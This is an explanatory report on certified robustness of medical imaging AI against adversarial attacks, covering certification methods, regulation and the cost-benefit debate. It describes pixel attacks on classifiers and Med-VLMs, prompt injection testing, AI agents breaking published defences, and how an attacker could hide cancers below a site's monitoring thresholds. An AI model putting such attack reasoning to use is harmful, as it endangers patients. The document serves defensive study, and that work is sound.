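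They tested the method on 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, with four classifiers, four attacks and random noise. On data similar to the calibration images, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins. A valid limit with α = 0.05 should hold in at least 95%. Small bins in the test data may explain some of the failures. On CT images of organs that differed from the calibration images, the limit for the ResNet-18 classifier held in 57% of bins with random noise and 23% under the PGD attack.

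The limits were also loose. For ResNet-18 on familiar data, they differed from the measured gap by 0.44 to 0.59 on average. The gap can never exceed 1, so limits this loose will usually hold even if the reasoning behind them is unsound.

CalCErt is still an estimate rather than a certificate. It has worked well on familiar data against the attacks tried so far, and Fillioux and colleagues call the work exploratory. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) had earlier derived an exact formula that bounds the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They too had only approximate bounds for calibration error.

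### Networks that need no sampling

CalCErt would stand on firmer ground if the network had a known limit on how fast its output can change. This limit is called the Lipschitz constant, K. If the input moves by a distance d, the output moves by at most K × d. Suppose a two-class model answers "tumour" when its score is positive and "normal" when it is negative. Its certified radius is then

R = |score| / K

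With a score of 0.6 and K = 1, no change smaller than 0.6 can alter the label. The certificate requires only one run of the model and has no sampling error.

It is hard to find a small enough K. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid limit, but 30 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give about 190,000, even if the network is far more stable than that. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1.

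*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Its layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them. To combine information from neighbouring parts of the image, the network shifts some features sideways by one position. The paper proves that a convolution applied separately to each feature preserves distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

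Ordinary training would soon make the matrices lose their orthogonality, and earlier methods used a lot of computation to preserve it. LipNeXt uses a fast approximate update that keeps the matrices nearly orthogonal, then corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. An auditor should still check the finished weights, since any remaining error could make K slightly larger than 1.

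On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 41.2% at radius 0.14 and 22.4% at radius 1.0. The second figure is 8 points higher than that of the best earlier network of this type, but far below the 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues reached with smoothing. Clean accuracy was also low, at 57.0% for the network trained for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the other. Certification takes almost no extra computation with such a network, but a hospital using one would get more wrong answers.

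Medical use faces two further obstacles. Many medical datasets are small, and larger versions of LipNeXt overfitted small datasets, so their certified accuracy fell until Hu and colleagues added artificially generated training images. Most existing Med-VLMs also can't be converted, because their attention layers have no easily calculated Lipschitz constant. Someone would have to train a new model on images and reports, and Hu and colleagues leave training on image-text pairs to future work.

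It is also unclear how much of a reported gain is luck. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits. The networks differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the training data. All ten were at least 99.4% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a verifier, a program that searches for a proof of robustness, for up to five minutes per image. At an L∞ limit of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks.

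This limit gave the most extreme result. The average share of certified images fell from 81.6% at a limit of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference in stability between two networks changed whether many images were certified. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Le and Cao list LipNeXt among 11 papers that report improvements without confidence intervals. Their findings mean that results for one trained network may not hold for a retrained one. The findings do not show that LipNeXt's 8-point gain was luck, since the networks they tested were small and had no built-in Lipschitz limit. Choosing the best of several seeds is unreliable, because on the Mars photographs the networks that did best on one half of the test images were often not the best on the other half.

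### Changes described in words

All the radii so far measure changes in pixels. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) instead certifies robustness to changes that a user describes in words. It is the only one of the six approaches designed for image-text classifiers.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether darker staining would change a label. It writes two sentences, "An H&E image patch of tumor" and "A darkly stained H&E image patch of tumor". Their embeddings define a plane. The method splits the image embedding into a part that lies in this plane and a part perpendicular to it. It then rotates the first part towards the second sentence and leaves the other part alone:

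γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

Here φ is the angle, e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, r is the length of the part in the plane, and z⊥ is the part perpendicular to the plane. The difference between the scores of any two labels is a simple function of φ, so the method can calculate exactly where the label changes. In one example, a photograph of gyoza kept its label until it was 77% of the way to "triangular gyoza", when the label changed to "samosa". The calculation needs no noisy copies or extra training data.

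The proof applies to the rotated embedding, but the embedding of a real slide with darker staining may differ from it. To allow for this, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* introduces a budget for the mismatch between images and text. The label is guaranteed if its lead over each other label exceeds the budget times the distance between their embeddings.

For medical classifiers, this condition may be very hard to meet. In the earlier example of a tissue patch with similarities of 0.31 to "tumour" and 0.27 to "normal tissue", the guarantee holds only for a budget below 0.09. But an image and a sentence with a similarity of 0.31 are 1.17 apart, so a budget that covers the usual distance between an image and its own description would be 13 times that limit. The paper states that the guarantee becomes conservative when this distance is large. Its experiments used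 budgets chosen by the user, because measuring the real mismatch would have required extra annotation.

The researchers also compared the rotation with sequences of everyday photographs, measuring the share of each path along which the label stayed the same. For aircraft seen from different angles, the two shares differed by 26.8 percentage points on average. In several other tests they did not differ, but this can happen because the label never changed. The researchers used the model to order the photographs, which makes the comparison less independent.

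None of these photographs were medical. The method could be applied directly to a medical image-text classifier, but someone would first have to check its predictions against slides that a laboratory had deliberately stained more darkly. The laboratory would also have to choose changes that should not affect the diagnosis, because a guarantee that the label stays the same after a change to "a larger tumour" could be harmful.

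### The chance of failure under random changes

Probabilistic robustness is the chance that a model gives the right label when an image changes at random, for example because the patient moved.

Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two ordinary image classifiers on PathMNIST, the collection of colorectal tissue images. ResNet-18 was 90.68% accurate on clean images, and the larger ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate. The table shows their probabilistic robustness:

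| Random change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brighter | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Darker | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Very different patterns of risk can produce the same average. A score of 40% could mean that every image has a 60% chance of failing, or that 60% of images always fail and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a blurred scan would not help the patients whose images always fail.

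The figures are measurements without a proven limit, but simple statistics could provide one. If a model correctly labels 1,000 independent random blurs of an image, its true failure rate for that image under such blurs is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. Randomized smoothing uses the same kind of bound when all noisy copies of an image receive the same label.

A limit on random failures holds only for the kind and strength of blur tested. It also offers little protection against an attacker, who can search for a rare change that causes a failure. For motion and poor focus, however, it is more useful than a small L2 radius if the simulated blur resembles blur from the hospital's own equipment.

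### Average guarantees

Conformal methods use a set of held-out examples to choose a threshold with a known average error rate. The best-known version outputs a set of possible labels, such as "melanoma or harmless mole", which contains the correct one for, say, 90% of patients. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses the same idea to replace most of the work of randomized smoothing with a cheap test, called a proxy certificate. The procedure is as follows:

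1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled images that resemble future ones, and run the full certificate on each.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the model's score for the predicted label.
3. Set a threshold high enough that very few of the images without a certificate exceed it.
4. For a new image, choose the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies. Then add noise once more and approve the label if its score exceeds the threshold.

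The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future images will be falsely approved, even if the attacker picks the worst perturbation within the radius for each one. A false approval occurs when an attack has changed the label and the system approves it anyway. Since an attack can also raise an image's score, the threshold has to be set using a limit stricter than 5%. At radius 0.25 with σ = 0.5, no more than about 1.6% of the calibration images may lack a certificate and still score above the threshold.

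On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the full certificate approved 70.1% of images with 2,000 model runs per image, and the proxy approved 56.1% with 51. Using the full certificate only on images that the proxy rejected raised approval to 72.4% and took an average of 829 runs per image, but the overall guarantee was still an average one. The proxy did worse at larger radii, approving 29.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 54.7% for the full certificate, and none at 0.75.

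For a generative Med-VLM that takes one second per answer, 51 runs would take less than a minute instead of hours. But the model would need a score for each category of answer, and the paper's tests covered only image and text classifiers.

The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all images, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 5,611 of 10,000 images, the guarantee allows 500 false approvals, or about 9% of the approved images. The measured false-approval rate was lower, at 2.29% of all images.

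An average guarantee can also leave one group of patients unprotected. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skin images show melanoma. An attacker could make the system label every melanoma as harmless and approve the answer, and false approvals would still make up only 1% of all images. A per-image certificate with an error rate of 0.1% prevents this because it limits the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 0.1% for every image, including each melanoma.

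Tests on CIFAR-10 show that the risk varies by class in practice. At radius 0.12, the full certificate would have rejected about 12% of the cat and deer images that the proxy approved, but only 3.8% of the ships. Setting a separate threshold for each class would help, but it needs at least 62 calibration images per class at radius 0.25 and 244 at radius 0.5. Few hospitals have that many images of a rare disease. If the system chose the threshold by its own predicted label, a melanoma labelled as harmless would also get the threshold for harmless lesions.

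The average holds only while new patients and equipment resemble the calibration set. After changing scanners, the hospital would have to run the full certificate on a few hundred recent images and set the threshold again. These images would not need diagnoses.

| Approach | Object guaranteed | Kind of guarantee | Main assumptions | Medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified segmentation (Laousy and colleagues) | The label of each certified pixel | Per image, with a small chance of error | Fixed model, Gaussian noise, L2 limit | Chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy; no Med-VLM |
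| Certified confidence (Fillioux and colleagues) | The gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin | An estimate for groups of images, not a proof | The gradient at one point represents the whole region; new data resemble the calibration set | 11 MedMNIST tasks; no Med-VLM |
| Lipschitz-bounded network (Hu and colleagues) | The label | Per image, with no sampling error | Correct limit on every layer, L2 limit | None |
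| Semantic certification (*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*) | The label along a path between two descriptions | Exact for the embedding, conditional for real images | Text embeddings match real visual changes | None; tested on general CLIP models |
| Probabilistic robustness (Zhang and colleagues) | The chance of a correct label under random changes | A measured average; a statistical limit is possible | Simulated changes resemble real ones | PathMNIST; no Med-VLM |
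| Proxy certificate (*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*) | The rate of false approvals | An average over future images | New images resemble the calibration set, L2 limit | None |

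## What must an imaging model show before it is allowed into a clinic?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a certificate of robustness for medical imaging software. Manufacturers have to show that a product works on the intended patients and that they have managed its security risks. US guidance and the EU's AI Act both name adversarial attacks on the model's input, but the guidance is still a draft, and that part of the Act will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. A manufacturer can still submit a certificate as evidence that a particular defence works.

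### Products in or near use

In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a chest X-ray detector from DeepHealth. It uses a foundation model, which developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. The detector marks four categories of finding, including nodules and pneumothorax (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). The same foundation model analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe. DeepHealth describes training on X-ray images and doesn't mention text, so the detector may not be a Med-VLM.

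Software that drafts radiology reports is closer to the generative models in earlier sections. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary text for chest X-rays and had received the designation by June. Harrison.ai announced a breakthrough designation for its drafting software in November. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) also links to news of a designation for a generative vision-language model.

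An FDA breakthrough designation gives a manufacturer faster review and more contact with the agency, but the company still can't market the device until the FDA authorises it. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) describes the product as "for investigational use only" and reports that 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

Harrison.ai's software uses the current image, earlier images, the patient's clinical history and earlier reports. An attacker could alter any of these, and an image certificate would cover only the current image. The company reports that the software's draft reports cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and included, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The company's announcement gives no results under attack.

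Europe has gone further. Vara, a Berlin company, says it has the first CE certification for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. A CE mark lets a manufacturer sell a product throughout the EU. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* adds that the device is in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. The software can report only clearly normal examinations on its own, and at least one radiologist reads all the others.

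Vara's main published study covered 463,094 women, but it tested software that supported radiologists rather than working alone. This shows that a regulator may authorise one mode of use based on evidence from another, together with other safeguards. As The Next Web points out, it does not make the certification unsound.

### What the FDA asks for

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technology and test performance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

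This route gives manufacturers little reason to certify a model. The device already on sale probably has no certificate, and smoothing usually lowers clean accuracy. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues smoothed lost about six points of clean accuracy on everyday photographs. A chest X-ray product with a similar loss could look worse than an undefended competitor in the comparison that decides its clearance.

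In 2022, Congress added security requirements for medical devices to the main US law that governs them. The new section, 524B, applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Their manufacturers must maintain processes that give "a reasonable assurance" of security and submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The section does not mention adversarial examples or require proof of security.

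A certificate could help with that plan. Suppose researchers publish a new attack that changes an X-ray by 0.2 in L2 norm. A manufacturer with only an empirical defence has to test whether the attack works on its product. If a smoothed product has a certified radius of 0.25 on most test scans, the manufacturer can already rule out a changed answer on those scans and investigate the rest.

The Congressional Research Service notes that several types of radiology AI had been considered for exemption from 510(k) review. Section 524B requires security evidence in premarket submissions, so the manufacturer of an exempt device might never have to file it.

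The FDA issued its current general cybersecurity guidance in February 2026. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes the evidence the 2025 edition called for, including threat models, fuzz testing and penetration testing. In fuzz testing, software feeds the device many malformed or unexpected inputs, while in penetration testing specialists try to break in. Both resemble empirical robustness because they show how the product withstood the attempts someone made.

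The guidance that deals most directly with attacks on models is still a draft. The FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025 and marked it "Not for implementation". It listed the final version as a lower priority for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. A guide that the security company Blue Goat Cyber reviewed on 22 October still describes the guidance as a draft.

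In draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers of cyber devices to address threats including model evasion and data poisoning, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. Model evasion means altering an input to mislead a trained model, so it includes adversarial perturbations. Hogan Lovells lists adversarial training and input checks among the FDA's recommended defences.

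The draft may already matter in practice. Hogan Lovells reports a dramatic increase in AI-specific security questions from the FDA, even about products with no internet connection and a single USB port. The FDA also recognises CR515:2025, a report in which the medical device standards body AAMI lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices, including "adversarial evasion".

Most of the draft's testing advice is about ordinary accuracy. The FDA wants evidence that a device performs "predictably and reliably" in the patients it is intended for, with separate results for subgroups. It suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

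Two of its other requests would also help a reviewer judge a certificate, which depends on how images are prepared and on the exact model used. Manufacturers should describe how their software prepares each image and explain any difference between the model they tested and the one they released.

Under the draft, a manufacturer should also provide enough detail for "a competent AI practitioner" to build an equivalent model. But Le and Cao found that networks with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in certified robustness, so the manufacturer would have to certify the exact weights it plans to sell.

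### What may change for generative models

It is unclear whether the FDA has cleared a generative device. The Congressional Research Service had apparently found none by June 2026. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface that runs a fixed protocol, so the two sources may disagree about what counts as a generative device.

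In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA states that the paper is not guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency will expect in future submissions.

The paper suggests ten areas for laboratory testing, followed by a check in clinical conditions. In Innolitics' summary, one area includes adversarial prompts and prompt injection, another covers paraphrased questions and repeated runs, and none specifically covers small changes to a scan's pixels. A manufacturer could therefore do well in all ten areas without testing for the pixel attacks that succeeded against MedGemma.

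The FDA is also concerned that representative testing may not work for generative AI devices, because they accept too many different inputs and produce too many different outputs for a sample to cover, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A robustness certificate leaves the larger part of this problem unsolved. It covers infinitely many altered images, but all of them lie very close to one scan, so it does not show how the model will handle a different patient, disease or question.

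A certificate for one component would not be enough either. The paper proposes testing the final device as patients or clinicians will use it, rather than the foundation model alone. A guarantee about the image encoder, such as the one Xia and colleagues proved, would need a further argument that the written finding also stays the same.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest because it helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a premarket study covers one model version and one test population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is still sound for gradual changes such as new scanners.

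The argument is much weaker for targeted attacks. Vara's monitoring system tracks equipment, cancer detection and recall rates at each site, and returns a site to full radiologist reading if the figures fall outside set limits. Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in Vara's study. At that rate, a site that screens 5,000 women a month would find about 34 cancers. That number would typically vary by about six through chance, so an attacker who hid three cancers would probably not trigger an alarm.

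### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The measures must suit the risks and circumstances. The article doesn't require a proof of robustness, so a manufacturer could choose input checks, adversarial training, smoothing or a combination.

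Under the EU AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess that device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for such products to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* confirms that this date covers medical devices. Vara presents its monitoring as the human oversight that the Act requires, but that duty does not yet apply to its product.

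Until then, the main law is the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including for information security, and to set out protections against unauthorised access. The MDR does not mention adversarial examples, but a robustness certificate could form part of the manufacturer's verification records, alongside the clinical evidence.

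Article 15 may not apply in full even in 2028. The European Union now allows the European Commission to limit individual requirements, including this one, where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Manufacturers could argue that the MDR's security and risk rules are equivalent. But according to the new regulation, the AI Act addresses AI-specific risks, including attacks by third parties, and adds to product law without duplicating it. This supports keeping the explicit duty on adversarial examples.

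The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the MDR and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of that list where Article 15 does not apply directly. If legislators moved medical devices there too, the duty would have to come from medical device law instead.

If a manufacturer sells at least one unit of a model before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. However, providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

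If an assessor considered smoothing a significant design change, the manufacturer would have to meet all the high-risk requirements at once, while a competitor that left its older model undefended would not. This could discourage manufacturers from adding a certified defence later.

### Standards for robustness and risk

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, published in 2023, explains how to choose and use formal methods to prove properties of a network. One such property is stability, which means the output stays the same for all inputs in a defined region. A proof of stability covers both deliberate and accidental changes to the input within that region.

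Randomized smoothing doesn't fit this standard perfectly, because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. An assessor who expected a deterministic proof might reject the method or treat it as statistical. The manufacturer should state the error rate and agree on its use with the assessor before testing.

Under ISO 14971, medical device manufacturers manage risk by identifying hazards, estimating the probability and severity of harm, reducing the risks and verifying that each measure works. The standard covers data and system security but does not prescribe a test for adversarial attacks. A certificate could verify one of these measures, protection against image changes up to a stated size.

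The probability of a deliberate attack is hard to estimate because there is no record of such attacks on diagnostic models. Security assessors therefore usually judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A certificate makes perturbations within the radius essentially useless to an attacker, but it doesn't make it any harder to mislead the model with false clinical text or an inserted tumour.

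ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to check whether a safety measure creates new hazards. Smoothing may create one, because its noise can hide small findings. The risk file for a chest X-ray product that uses smoothing should therefore list missed nodules and abstentions as hazards of the defence.

The table compares the main documents as of December 2026:

| Document and status | Does it mention adversarial attack? | Proof or test evidence? | Could a certificate count? |
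|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B: in force | No, it covers security in general | Security processes and a plan for vulnerabilities | Yes, as supporting evidence |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance: final, February 2026 | It covers device security in general | Threat models and security tests | Yes, alongside those tests |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled software: draft, January 2025 | Yes, as model evasion | Risk assessment and test evidence | Yes, for small perturbations |
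| AAMI CR515:2025: recognised by the FDA | Yes, as adversarial evasion | Threat modelling and risk assessment | Yes, to verify a defence |
| FDA paper on generative devices: for discussion only | Yes, for prompts | Benchmarks and clinical checks | Possibly, if future guidance allows it |
| AI Act, Article 15: medical devices from August 2028 | Yes, by name | Suitable measures, with no proof required | Yes, for one kind of attack |
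| MDR: in force | No, it covers information security | Verification, validation and clinical evidence | Yes, as part of verification |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2: published in 2023 | A stability proof covers deliberate changes | Proof by formal methods | Yes, but smoothing fits imperfectly |
| ISO 14971: 2019 edition | No, but it covers security risks | Evidence that risk controls work | Yes, to verify a risk control |

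### Submitting a certificate as evidence

None of these documents sets a minimum radius or certified accuracy, so the manufacturer has to justify both. It should start with the attack it wants to prevent and the smallest finding that must change the answer.

The robustness claim should also be worded precisely. The colon-tissue classifier with fixed tokens had a certified accuracy of 67.6% at radius 0.25 on 500 patches. Calling it "robust to adversarial attack" would be misleading, but it would be defensible to say that it correctly labelled about 68% of test patches and certified those labels against any image change with an L2 norm below 0.25. The claim should also give the image size (224 by 224 pixels), the pixel scale (0 to 1) and the error rate (0.1% per patch).

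With 500 patches, the 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy is about 63% to 72%. This sampling error is separate from the 0.1% error rate for each certificate. If all the patches came from one laboratory, the interval would also be a poor guide to certified accuracy at other laboratories. A manufacturer could report certified accuracy separately for at least three sites and for each important patient group, as the FDA advises for ordinary accuracy.

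The submission should report clean accuracy, abstentions and the number of wrong answers that received certificates. It should compare certified accuracy with that of a program that always gives the same answer.

Outsiders may find little of this evidence. The FDA publishes summaries for many cleared devices, but detailed security files usually remain confidential. In Europe, the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and Class III devices, but not for Class IIb software such as Vara's. Vara's account of its certification covers performance drift but not adversarial attacks, though the company may still have tested for them.

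A hospital can require robustness test results as a condition of purchase. It should also ask for the attack methods, the perturbation limits and any certificates, because a vendor that says "we tested adversarial robustness" may have run only a one-step attack, which a competent attacker would easily improve on.

### What an update does to a certificate

A certificate applies to one exact system. If the weights, denoiser, image scaling or label wording change, existing certificates still describe the old version but provide no guarantee about the new one.

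US law allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the final guidance of August 2025 also explains when a change still needs a new submission. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn, which applies if the manufacturer specifies the changes at the first assessment.

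Certification could be one of the tests in such a plan. For example, the manufacturer could promise to release a retrained model only if its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is no more than two percentage points below the old model's. The test set must be large enough to detect that difference. If certified accuracy is about 68% and each model is tested on a separate set of 1,000 images, the margin of error for the difference is about four points. Reducing it to two points would take about 4,200 images per model. Testing both models on the same images would usually require fewer.

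Recertifying a classifier on 1,000 images takes about half an hour at the 1.9 seconds per image reported for PromptSmooth. For a generative model that needs 10,000 answers per image, at one second each, the same 1,000 images would take 116 days on one processor. A manufacturer that updates such a model monthly would need several processors or a smaller test.

After a small update to a model, the manufacturer may be able to keep part of an old certificate. For the tissue patch, the old model had a lower bound of 98.65% of the votes for "tumour" and a radius of 0.55. If the manufacturer runs the old and new models on the same 1,000 new noisy copies of the patch and they never disagree, it can be 99.9% confident that they disagree on less than 0.7% of all possible copies. The correction in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* then gives the new model a radius of 0.51. This takes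 2,000 model runs instead of 10,000, but raises the combined chance of error to 0.2%.

If the hospital needed only a radius of 0.25, the guarantee for the same patch would hold through a much larger update, as long as the old and new versions disagreed on no more than about 14.5% of noisy copies. But the manufacturer has to measure this disagreement for each image, because an average of 1% could hide a few scans on which the new version changed most of its votes.

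Updates are harder to control when a device relies on another company's foundation model, because that company may change the model without consulting the device manufacturer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes, and is also considering a voluntary confidential file through which foundation-model developers could give it information about their models.

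A manufacturer can use randomized smoothing to certify a model it accesses through a cloud service, but it can't maintain the certificate if the model changes without notice. For this method, a commitment from the provider to announce updates would be more useful than details of the architecture. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes.

A manufacturer can also check for silent changes by sending the service the same stored noisy images every night. If an update changes the labels of 0.5% of such images, a set of 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one whose label changes. This works best when the service normally gives identical answers to identical inputs. Even one changed label should suspend the certificate until the manufacturer finds the cause, because a different model may now be reading the scans.

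## When is a provable guarantee worth its cost in clinical use?

A certificate is most likely to be worth its cost when no radiologist will read the scans the software reports, an outsider could have altered those scans, and a person can handle the cases the software can't certify. In most other uses, cheaper controls stop more attacks. On colon tissue, PromptSmooth's setting with the largest radius outperforms its most accurate setting only if attackers alter more than a third of all images.

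### The case for certificates, premise by premise

The argument for certificates has four premises: wrong answers harm patients, attackers keep breaking defences that researchers have tested but not proved, a proof holds against future attacks within its bound, and an auditor can check a proof.

Wrong answers harm patients, but most are not caused by attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attacker can succeed without perturbing anything, by submitting ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. They call this the test set attack, and any defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes it easier. PromptSmooth misclassifies 18% of unaltered colon patches at its most accurate setting and 46% at its largest-radius setting.

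Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagreed on this point, arguing that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. This matters in medicine because someone who needs a wrong answer on one particular scan can't rely on the model making an error there by chance.

The second premise has strong support. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. In its final results, AI agents working without human help broke 37% of real-world defences between them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% and the newer Opus 4 broke 30%. Agents have become far more capable since then, so a defence without a proof will probably survive for less time than it used to.

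A breakable defence can still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues say that a malware detector may be worth running if evading it forces attackers to make burdensome changes. Athalye and colleagues say that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. Both are right, because a few more seconds of computing would not deter an attacker, whereas having to break into a hospital might.

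Nobody disputes the mathematics of the third premise, but *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) challenges the conclusion users will draw from it. An attacker who changes a scan by more than the certified radius may produce a wrong answer that is also certified. A hospital therefore can't use a certificate to determine whether someone has tampered with the scan.

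Cullen and colleagues also warn that certified radii help attackers by showing them where not to search, so only trusted users should see them. This precaution does little for an open model, because anyone with the weights can calculate the radii. They worry more that a "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. They acknowledge the counterargument that partial security is better than none, but expect complacency to outweigh the benefit. This prediction is plausible, but they offer no measurements of how users behave.

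The fourth premise is true only if the auditor checks the proof as well as the numbers. At PromptSmooth's reported speed, an auditor could repeat the certification of 500 patches in about 16 minutes without inventing an attack. But the rerun would reproduce the invalid certificates, because the flaw is in refitting the tokens to each image. Cullen and colleagues recommend a shared, open code library modelled on OpenDP, a privacy software project whose contributors check proofs as well as code.

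### The reviewers' dispute over PromptSmooth

Hussein and colleagues submitted PromptSmooth to the 2024 MICCAI conference on medical image computing. The three reviewers recommended a weak reject, a weak accept and an accept, and the second changed to an accept after reading the authors' reply. Three meta-reviewers then weighed the reviews and the reply. Two recommended acceptance and one recommended rejection.

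One reviewer objected that images can contain many kinds of noise besides Gaussian. The authors replied that Gaussian noise is an intermediate step towards a guarantee against L2 attacks. This is a good answer, because the noise is part of the defence rather than the threat. But they went too far when they promised robustness against "any norm-based adversarial attack", because an attacker with even a small L∞ budget can easily exceed a certified L2 radius of 0.25.

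The meta-reviewer who recommended rejection was not convinced and asked, "Why should adversarial attacks be constrained under L2 norm?" The question came after the authors' reply, so they had no chance to answer it in the published exchange. The best answer is that attacks need not obey any norm, and researchers use the L2 norm because Gaussian noise gives a simple, exact radius in it. The proof covers only changes within that radius, so a hospital still has to explain why an attacker would make changes that small.

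The same meta-reviewer doubted that the topic was "of major interest" for real clinical applications, but gave no evidence. Whether that doubt is fair depends on how attackers behave, how often they attack and how serious each kind of error is.

### Would attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes. They found no compelling example, although more than fifty papers on defences had assumed small perturbations. An attacker can, for instance, make a self-driving car miss a stop sign by knocking the sign over.

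They also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed background pixels without that limit, leaving the digit readable, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a line across the image also fooled it, after a median of six tries.

Medicine is a better example than stop signs of a setting where an attacker might need to make invisible changes, but it is still imperfect. If a dishonest insurance claimant alters a scan, the auditor who later checks it usually has no original for comparison, so the scan only has to look genuine. The claimant could therefore change the contrast or background by far more than any certified radius. The change would have to be invisible only if the auditor could get the original from the scanner's archive, and then comparing the two files would reveal any change, however small.

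Evidence from other industries partly supports the critics. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about the six most studied types of attack. All six applied somewhere in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they rarely get. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions.

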